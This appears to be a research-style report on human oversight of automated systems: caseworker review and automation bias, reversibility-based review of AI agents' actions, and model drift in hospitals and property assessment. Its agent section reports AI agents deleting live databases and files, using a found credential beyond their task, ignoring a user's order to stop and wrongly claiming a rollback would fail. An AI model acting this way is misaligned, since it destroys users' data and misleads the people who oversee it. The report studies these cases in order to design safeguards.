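Suppose the invented benefits agency uses the better model from an earlier example. The model decides 1,000 cases a week and gets 2% of them wrong. A caseworker checks every case and catches half of the 20 errors, so ten errors a week still get through, or 520 a year.

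The results for the nurses and the students make it plausible to assume that reviewers catch half of the errors. Planners may hope for a higher rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag possible mistakes in food stamp cases, and assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. At that rate, four errors a week would get through. But those reviewers would see only flagged cases, where errors should be more common than one in every 50 and therefore easier to notice.

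The caseworker can also overturn correct decisions. There are 980 of these each week, so if she overturns 1% of them, she adds about ten errors, which offsets the ten she caught. At 3% she adds 29, and the total rises to 39, nearly twice as many as with no review. In a later experiment by Epping and colleagues, people looking for rare cancerous blood cells raised false alarms on roughly 10% to 15% of healthy ones. Benefit claims may be easier to judge than blood cells, but when errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can add more errors than the reviewer catches.

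The total also gives wrong payments and wrong refusals equal weight, although wrong refusals can do more lasting harm. The agency could therefore let overrides that grant a payment take effect at once, but require a second check for overrides that refuse one.

### Measures to improve detection

An agency can hide cases with known answers among the real ones. Epping and colleagues tried a version of this with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. One image in three was a test item, and users learned the right answer immediately after labelling it. A fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When half of the test items, rather than a fifth, showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. The higher share of cancerous test items made people more willing to answer "yes", which helps when misses do more harm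 than false alarms.

Copying this design would be expensive, because the agency would need 500 test cases for every 1,000 real ones. A smaller number can still measure how well reviewers perform. If caseworkers catch about half of the errors, the agency can estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points by planting 100. At five planted cases per caseworker each week, one caseworker would need 20 weeks to review them all, and a team of ten would need two. The agency would have to remove the planted cases before sending any letters.

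Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this, as did the cadets, and some of them still abandoned correct answers. Neither result shows whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one.

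*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined an initial judgement with planted errors. Twelve experts scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts tended to agree less with the altered scores. Given one altered score and one sound one, their level of agreement would identify the altered one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors. Recording a first judgement also lets the agency count how often a caseworker was right before the model changed her mind.

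Adding reviewers can help or harm, depending on how the agency combines their answers. If the average person misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote is even more likely to miss them. This happened when Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers on a set of images, 10% of which showed cancerous cells. An agency could instead let any one reviewer stop a case, though this would increase false alarms. If two reviewers each missed half of the errors independently, both would miss a quarter, and five errors a week would pass instead of ten. Reviewers who see the same misleading score will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

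Combining probability estimates works better than combining yes-or-no answers. In the experiment on the labelling platform, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues asked other groups how likely each image was to show a cancerous cell, and used the test items to correct the groups' tendency to guess too low. With this method, the miss rate was about 9% and the false alarm rate about 3%.

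Warnings about specific cases are also promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six invented patients with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial does not show which of the two cues helped, and the traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

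General warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that warnings helped non-experts in a simulated medical task. But the hiring and lending professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one despite an explicit warning.

In the experiments that tested them, explanations did little to help people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to ignore poor advice over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Bad AI advice also misled the Pakistani physicians despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether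 training helped somewhat.

None of these experiments tested a limit on caseload, but one seems necessary. A caseworker who checks 1,000 cases in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the agency needs more than four caseworkers to check them all. With fewer, it could have them properly check a random sample and the riskiest cases instead of signing everything.

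### From a short test to a caseworker's year

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little reason to check the advice. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic work, which included all four that found no automation bias.

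A test can also make oversight look better than it is in normal work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an AI system that drafted follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff liked the system, and its questions were better than those in past records. But staff who worked without AI in the same trial did just as well, perhaps because they took more care than usual during a trial. Comparing the AI's questions only with past records would have wrongly suggested that the AI caused the improvement.

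The strongest evidence in favour of human judgement comes from real casework. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in one US county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also see an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the child's risk of later entering foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

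The workers did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although a trial without human decision-makers was legally and practically impossible. The teams had information that the algorithm lacked, discussed each case together and were free to disagree with the score. A lone caseworker who sees only the model's inputs lacks the first two advantages, so this result does not show that she would improve the model's decisions.

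Other field studies show that officials' responses to scores are hard to predict. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts that workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In a field experiment by Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, predictions of how long people would stay unemployed changed how caseworkers distributed their effort, but not as intended. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure alone does not show whether they were right to reject the rest.

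A 45-question test also leaves out many of the conditions a caseworker faces over a year. She may see thousands of correct flags before the model starts to fail, while her manager asks why her backlog is growing. She rarely learns whether a refusal was wrong, so she gets little of the feedback that helped people on the labelling platform. An experimenter can score every answer, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must also judge fairness, where the right answer may be disputed or change over time.

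### Accountability and appeal

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, also connects oversight to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy. A claimant can tell a caseworker that her payslips were late because her employer had gone bankrupt. The caseworker can take this into account, give reasons for the decision and answer for it later. A low catch rate in routine checks is also a poor argument against appeals, because in an appeal the claimant brings new evidence and points out the suspected mistake.

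A caseworker can be accountable only for decisions she had the time, information and authority to change. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for a system's failures. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control. They recommend adding oversight of results across many cases, which fits Green's proposal to rely more on institutions.

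An institution can also test its reviewers, as The Parliament Magazine's article says the AI Act should require. Before launch, the agency could mix 100 planted errors into its caseworkers' ordinary files and tell the approval committee how many errors the caseworkers caught and how many correct decisions they overturned. If the caseworkers catch half of the errors, the committee should expect to miss ten errors a week and decide whether that is acceptable before it counts human review as a safeguard.

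## Records of AI agents: review of single actions

An AI agent does more than recommend a decision to a caseworker. It carries out a task in many small actions, such as searching records, sending messages, paying bills or changing a database. It takes each action by calling a tool, a function in another program. Anyone who oversees an agent therefore has to choose which actions to check and how carefully.

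An impact level for the whole system doesn't help much in deciding which actions a person should review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 reversible steps and one irreversible step. If the level reflects the irreversible step and requires human approval, someone has to approve all 1,001. If it reflects the typical step, nobody checks the irreversible one. The level can also go out of date without any change to the model, because an agent that could only read messages last week can move money this week if someone connects a payment tool.

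### Sorting actions

Review by action starts with a list of everything the agent's tools allow it to do. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider such an inventory more important for legal compliance than classifying the agent's design. For each action, the organisation asks whether anyone can undo it and for how long, how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom. If an action is reversible and a mistake would do little harm, the agent takes it without approval, and staff check a sample of these actions while they can still be undone. A person must confirm any other action before the agent takes it.

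The organisation can shorten the list of actions that need confirmation by making more actions reversible. The agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or schedule a payment for the next day. Backups that the agent can't access make deletions reversible. A spending limit caps the loss, though it doesn't recover any money.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system built on this principle. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it saves a snapshot after each command. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual while asking the user fewer questions. The file system can't undo a leak,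 such as an attacker reading a password, so it prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

Permissions have to come from the software around the model. An agent that only summarises emails, for example, needs no tool for deleting them. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is only a suggestion, which the model may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

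### An agent that handles refunds

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles 200 refund requests a day and takes 20 actions on each, or 4,000 in total. The shop holds every refund for 24 hours, then sends the customer the payment and a standard email at the same time.

| Action | Number a day | Can the shop undo it? | Who bears a mistake? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders and messages | 3,000 | Not if data leaks | Customers | Access only to the current customer's records |
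| Draft notes, update orders | 795 | Yes, from saved versions | The shop | Sample afterwards |
| Refund up to £100 | 130 | Yes, for 24 hours | The shop | Sample within 24 hours |
| Refund over £100 | 20 | Yes, for 24 hours | The shop | Confirm first |
| Refuse a refund | 50 | Only if someone notices | Customers | Confirm first |
| Delete a customer's account | 5 | No | Customers | Confirm first |

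The £100 limit comes from the cost of checking. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and costs £1 in wages, 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and staff catch half of the wrong ones they check. Each check then saves an average of 1% of the refund, so it pays for itself only on refunds above £100. If routine checks during the 24-hour delay would catch half of the wrong refunds anyway, confirmation prevents half as much loss, and the limit can rise to £200.

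Refusals need confirmation even when the amount is small. The customer may have a legal right to the money, and a customer who gives up won't tell the shop about its mistake.

Staff confirm 75 actions a day, which takes two and a half hours. Checking all 4,000 with the same care would take 133 hours, or a full working day for about 17 people.

However, sorting single actions can miss their combined effect. Ten refunds of £90 to the same customer would each pass without confirmation, although together they come to £900. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The shop therefore also needs limits per customer and per day. If small refunds normally total £3,900 a day, it could set the daily limit at £5,000. A faulty agent that issued a £99 refund every second would reach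 that limit in under a minute, and staff could still cancel the payments before the money went out.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that, while an action awaits confirmation, an agent hold back only the steps that depend on it. For example, the agent can continue with other customers while a £300 refund waits for approval.

### How many actions are irreversible

The best available estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built their own software on Claude. It then used Claude to classify each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far:

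- 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer;
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way;
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The figures don't show whether a human was involved in the irreversible actions. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

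Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions often make mistakes easy to undo. Mistakes in other work can be much harder to undo. Without the 24-hour delay, the imaginary shop's agent would take 155 irreversible actions a day, paying refunds and deleting accounts. These would make up 3.9% of its actions, almost five times Anthropic's average.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these supported medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but some could make financial transactions.

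Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. A tool that changes something may also be easy to reverse, so his 65% doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 0.8%. Together the two studies suggest that most individual actions by agents do no lasting damage, even though agents increasingly have tools that could cause it.

### How the classifications can err

For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not manually inspect customer data, but it validated Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. The classifications were nearly always right when they showed no human involvement, but they sometimes showed human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with a human involved is probably below 73%. Some of the riskiest actions may have been simulations or security tests. The classifications may also have missed some human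 review, since a customer's staff may have reviewed actions later in ways that Anthropic couldn't see.

Because irreversible actions are rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort their estimated share. If Claude had missed half of them and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%. If it had caught them all but mislabelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%.

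An organisation that sorts its own agent's tools faces similar errors. Yan had a language model classify 120 tools by their names, descriptions and input fields, and compared the results with labels from three people. In a simulation where the user had banned one type of action, such as deletion, the system failed to block 14% of the banned tools and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases only reduced the misses to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary tools may be lower.

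The same command can also have different effects depending on where it runs. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Filters that block the usual delete command don't reliably prevent deletion, since an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. Rules based on a command's effect on data are harder to get around than rules based on its wording.

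### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service that writes software with an AI agent. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. According to Fortune (2025), the agent first said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. An organisation should therefore find out in advance what it can restore, rather than ask the agent after an accident.

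Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes car rental software. An agent running in the coding program Cursor was working in a test environment when it found an access key on the user's computer for the company's entire account with its hosting provider, Railway. The agent used the key to delete the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete.

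Railway already had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it everywhere. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that customers who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to cancel. The same deletion took effect at once through the interface for other programs, which the agent used. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. When an organisation sorts actions by reversibility, it has to check every route by which an agent could take them.

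Recovering the data did not undo all the harm. The founder of PocketOS spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Many other users have lost data permanently. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They could tell whether recovery was possible in some of the cases of harm or demonstrated attacks. Of these, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% caused losses that nobody could fully repair. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, so these figures don't measure how often agents make mistakes or how often an ordinary mistake is permanent.

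### Later review under EU law

Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing an AI agent's irreversible actions only after they happen can be legally insufficient, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its risks. Their examples include emails to outsiders, financial transactions and changes to live databases. Such actions may need a confirmation prompt, a way to undo them or limits on what the agent does automatically.

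The conclusion applies only if the provider's risk assessment finds that the irreversible outcome leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An email that cannot be unsent, for example, may pose no such risk. The condition is sensible, but it leaves much to the judgment of providers, who usually assess their own systems.

The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, so the main duty under the Act would be to tell customers they were dealing with AI. An agent that stopped benefit payments would be high-risk, and its operator would struggle to justify checking for mistakes only after claimants had lost their homes. This is a legal interpretation, not a court ruling. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had not issued guidance specifically on agents.

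### Approving without reading

Many people who use agents approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

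The prompts are often uninformative. A user asked to approve running a program called setup.py can't tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear (some reports involved both).

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. New users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many were still watching. Anthropic benefits commercially if people find the agent convenient, but its argument is sound for slow, reversible work. Watching is much less useful when damage happens quickly. In *'I broke something'*,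 Fadilpašić (2026) reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions, either. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each person worked under one of three systems:

| System | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
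|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model decides which actions to ask about | 10 | 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Even among people who had to approve every action, 12 of 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet. People who could set rules in advance mostly chose "ask" instead of "allow" or "never", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

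The experiment used no real money or files, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. It took only a few minutes, so long-term fatigue can't explain the results. Some participants may have found the extra actions helpful, since nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

A prompt could at least state what the action will change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, whether the user can undo it. But for rare and irreversible actions, it is safer not to give the agent the tool. The shop's staff could delete each day's five customer accounts themselves in a few minutes.

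## Long-run studies: performance and fairness over years

Long-run studies test models against changes that really took place. Researchers leave a model alone or update it as its owner might, then compare its predictions with what happened over months or years. This can reveal a model that gets slightly worse every year, a problem that permission prompts can't prevent because they only stop individual actions. Simulations don't show how often this decline happens.

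### Surgical risk models from 2013 to 2023

The American College of Surgeons publishes a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of complications after an operation. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built three models with a structure similar to the calculator's to study how their performance and fairness would change over time. They used records of 172,345 operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013. One model predicted death within 30 days of surgery, one unplanned readmission, and one pneumonia. None used race or ethnicity as an input.

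The researchers then scored the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on another 1.57 million operations. They measured performance for all patients together and compared it between women and men and between Black and White patients. Other racial groups were too small to follow by quarter.

Each model had one version that never changed and one with a monitor, based on the ADWIN method, that checked for worsening calibration across all patients. After an alarm, a testing procedure chose the mildest correction that would help, or left the model alone. This led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. All three models needed their first correction in 2014, only a year after the training data.

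This study tested the models retrospectively, not in clinical use, so staff never acted on the predictions in ways that could change the outcomes.

Some gaps widened and others narrowed. Accuracy here is the share of patients the model correctly flags or correctly leaves unflagged, and calibration error is the average distance between predicted and actual risk.

| Model | Groups | Gap in | Without updates | With updates |
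|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | No clear improvement |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Calibration error | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |
| Pneumonia | Black and White patients | Accuracy | Widened | Still widened |
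| Readmission | Black and White patients | Accuracy | Stable | Stable |

The last row shows that a model can get worse without becoming less fair. The readmission model had the largest overall decline of the three, but it declined about equally for Black and White patients.

### The pneumonia model

In 2013, about 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia. The model flagged anyone whose predicted risk was above 3.7%, which found 72% of the cases, though only one flag in 12 was correct. It was right nine percentage points more often for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it found was 18 points lower for women (plausible range 1 to 34). Women had pneumonia less often, so their scores were probably lower and fewer of them crossed the cut-off. This meant fewer false alarms for healthy women but more missed cases among sick women. Even at the start, which sex the model treated better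 depended on the measure.

Over the next ten years, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The model had at first been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the decline presumably closed that lead before opening a gap in the other direction. The four recalibrations improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

The unchanged model's calibration stayed steady for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. By this measure the model became fairer, though nobody was better off. Recalibration then helped men more than women, which restored most of the gap that drift had closed. An agency that judged the updates by the gap alone would have rejected a correction that improved the predictions.

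The accuracy gap between women and men widened over the same years. Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that recalibration reduced some of this widening, but their statistical test found no effect.

They think the unequal benefit of recalibration probably comes from the size of the groups, since the data contained ten operations on men for every one on a woman. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk for a certain type of patient, and one correction has to serve both sexes:

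| What has changed | Risk after the correction | Remaining error for men | Remaining error for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk fell to 3% for everyone | 3% | None | None |
| It fell to 3% for men only | 3.09% | 0.09 points | 0.91 points |
| It fell to 3% for women only | 3.91% | 0.09 points | 0.91 points |

When everyone's risk changes in the same way, applying the same correction to everyone restores both performance and fairness. When only men's risk changes, that correction moves almost all the error from men to women, whose predictions had been right. When only women's risk changes, the overall figures barely change, so the monitor might never raise an alarm. The real effects were milder than in the example, because recalibration did not make women's predictions worse overall.

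Recalibrating the readmission model also involved a trade-off. Without updates, the model found a growing share of the patients who would be readmitted. Recalibration restored its overall accuracy but cut that share to below the 2013 level. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether a hospital considers it worse to miss a patient who would be readmitted or to follow up one who didn't need it.

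The individual trends deserve some caution. Davis and colleagues describe the work as exploratory, and they tested many measures and groups without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (1% instead of 5%). The general finding that overall performance and fairness gaps often moved separately over ten years is safer. A hospital that tracked only overall performance would therefore have learned little about fairness gaps.

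### Property values in Cook County

Liu studied a system whose decisions did take effect. The assessor of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates the value of every home, and owners pay property tax in proportion to that estimate. The office reassesses a third of the county each year, so a home generally keeps its assessed value for three years, even if its market price doubles.

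Assessments are regressive if they value cheap homes at a larger share of their selling price than expensive ones, because owners of cheap homes then pay a higher tax rate. Liu measured this with a slope, which is zero if the share is the same at every price and negative if the share falls as prices rise. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017. If a $100,000 home there was assessed at its full price, a typical $200,000 home would have been assessed at about $145,000, or 73% of its price.

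Even perfect assessments would give a slope somewhat below zero, because a home sold to an unusually eager buyer looks both expensive and under-assessed, and the reverse is true of one sold in a hurry. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its distance from zero.

Until 2018, the county used simple formulas for each township, and staff then made manual adjustments without documenting them. A new assessor introduced a machine-learning model that used much more detailed location data. Because of the three-year cycle, the county applied the same system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

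This staggered schedule let Liu use the suburbs as a comparison group, since they still had values from the old process when Chicago got its new ones. If Chicago's slope had risen by 0.25 and the suburbs' by 0.03 over the same months, the estimated effect of the reform would have been 0.22. The method assumes that the slopes would have moved in parallel without the reform, as they roughly did before it.

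| Area and year | Slope just before | Estimated effect on the slope | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22 | 40% and 28% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | about −0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, not clearly above zero | 17% and 16% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | +0.01, not clearly above zero | 27% and 27% |

In Chicago, the reform removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. Liu calculates, for example, that the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. This would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year in tax if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessed value. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and more successfully, but appeals did not undo the gain.

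The estimate for Chicago is large but rests on only three areas. Liu's preferred test gives a probability of 3% or 8% that chance alone would produce such a result, depending on whether the calculation includes neighbourhoods' racial composition. A stricter test, which measures how often a randomly chosen area would show an effect this large, cannot give a figure below one in three.

The machine-learning model may not account for all of the improvement. The office changed its data and procedures at the same time, and in 2021 it added a step that directly adjusted the assessed values of groups of homes towards their selling prices. Chicago's 2024 reassessment dropped that step and still kept about 70% of the improvement.

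### Why the same system had no effect in the southern suburbs

The northern suburbs had little left to correct, because their old values were already fairly accurate. The southern suburbs had been as regressive as Chicago in 2017, so they had room to improve but did not. Liu attributed this mostly to the housing market.

Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessed values did not change, so cheap homes became less over-assessed every month. The slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before any reassessment. The $200,000 home in the earlier example would now be assessed at 77% of its price instead of 73%.

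The boom ended in 2023, when prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods rose by only 4%, after rising by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022. The new values matched the price level each neighbourhood had reached, and they turned out too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising, the same system undervalued those neighbourhoods, which made the tax look fairer.

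Liu attributes about half of the difference between the two areas, measured across neighbourhoods, to the market's earlier correction and the other half to where the new values landed. The explanation for the second half is less certain. Liu rebuilt models from the assessor's archived data and found that a flexible model did slightly worse than a simple formula when the price trend broke in 2023, but the office used different models.

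An evaluator would have judged the reform a success from Chicago's results alone, but a failure from those of the southern suburbs. A benefits agency that replaced its model during a recession would face the same problem. If wrong refusals fell the following year, the cause might be the new model, the recovering job market or both.

### Clinical models in daily use

Drift can also arrive within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

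| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a higher share of them had an alert. But the total number of alerts also rose, and nurses had to deal with each one. The University of Michigan paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained.

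Davis and colleagues cite this episode as drift that disrupted the model's performance. But Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, and many may have been. They showed a sudden increase in workload, which may be reason enough to pause a system, but did not show a rise in the error rate.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in an algorithm that the US veterans' health service uses to identify high-risk patients. The algorithm scores more than five million people by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The researchers applied the original formula to each year's records. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 the share of flags that were correct had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of people wrongly flagged had risen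 by about 18,000.

Overall accuracy did not show this. Calculated from the published figures, it was 89.87% in both 2016 and 2020. The model correctly flagged fewer people but correctly left more unflagged, and the two changes cancelled out.

Most of the decline seems to come from label shift, which Asiaee and Aryan proved can change the share of correct flags even if the error rates stay fixed. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. At the 2016 error rates, that fall alone would have lowered the share of correct flags to 14.9%. The model hardly got worse at telling high-risk patients from the rest, so retraining it might have achieved little. Staff who relied on the flags still faced a larger share of false ones.

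Other models drift more gradually. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody changed the models. One predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day. Its ability to rank patients by risk fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 after that, which means the gap between its high and low scores was increasingly too wide.

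A hospital that tracked only ranking would have noticed the problem late, which matters where staff act on a fixed cut-off, because poor calibration changes who crosses it. The pattern isn't universal, since a system that used medical scans lost more of its ranking ability than the other three. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained on 2016 survey data to predict severe tooth loss. By 2024 its ranking score had fallen from 0.86 to 0.85, but it predicted about 27% more cases than occurred.

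Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more input data were missing or arrived late, whereas changes in patients' demographics mattered little. Data might arrive late because, for example, staff start entering blood pressure an hour later than before. The finding is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count empty fields immediately. However, the evidence comes from a single organisation, and a link between missing data and poor calibration does not prove that one caused the other.

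Some systems fail because they stop running. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images. Two of them stopped receiving images. In one case, staff had changed the label on a type of scan, so the software that forwards images no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems was the cause. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed either failure, because an algorithm that isn't running produces no results to check. The team noticed from a weekly email that lists how often each algorithm has run.

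### Models that stayed stable

Not every model declines. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. No model's ability to rank cases by risk changed significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to change how useful the predictions would have been for treatment decisions. Alerts from the sepsis models did not surge during the pandemic.

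Like the surgical study, this was a test on past records. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a software supplier with an interest in stable results. But the contrast with the American sepsis alerts suggests that the same pandemic could overload one hospital's staff with warnings and leave another's unaffected.

*Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (2024) reports on software in live use that predicts how long an operation will last. Its average error was 27 minutes, about half that of the hospital's schedule. Its performance did not measurably decline over ten months, even when many staff changed at the start of the academic year. Ten months may be too short to show a decline, however, since Kolla and colleagues' model was stable for two years before its performance fell.

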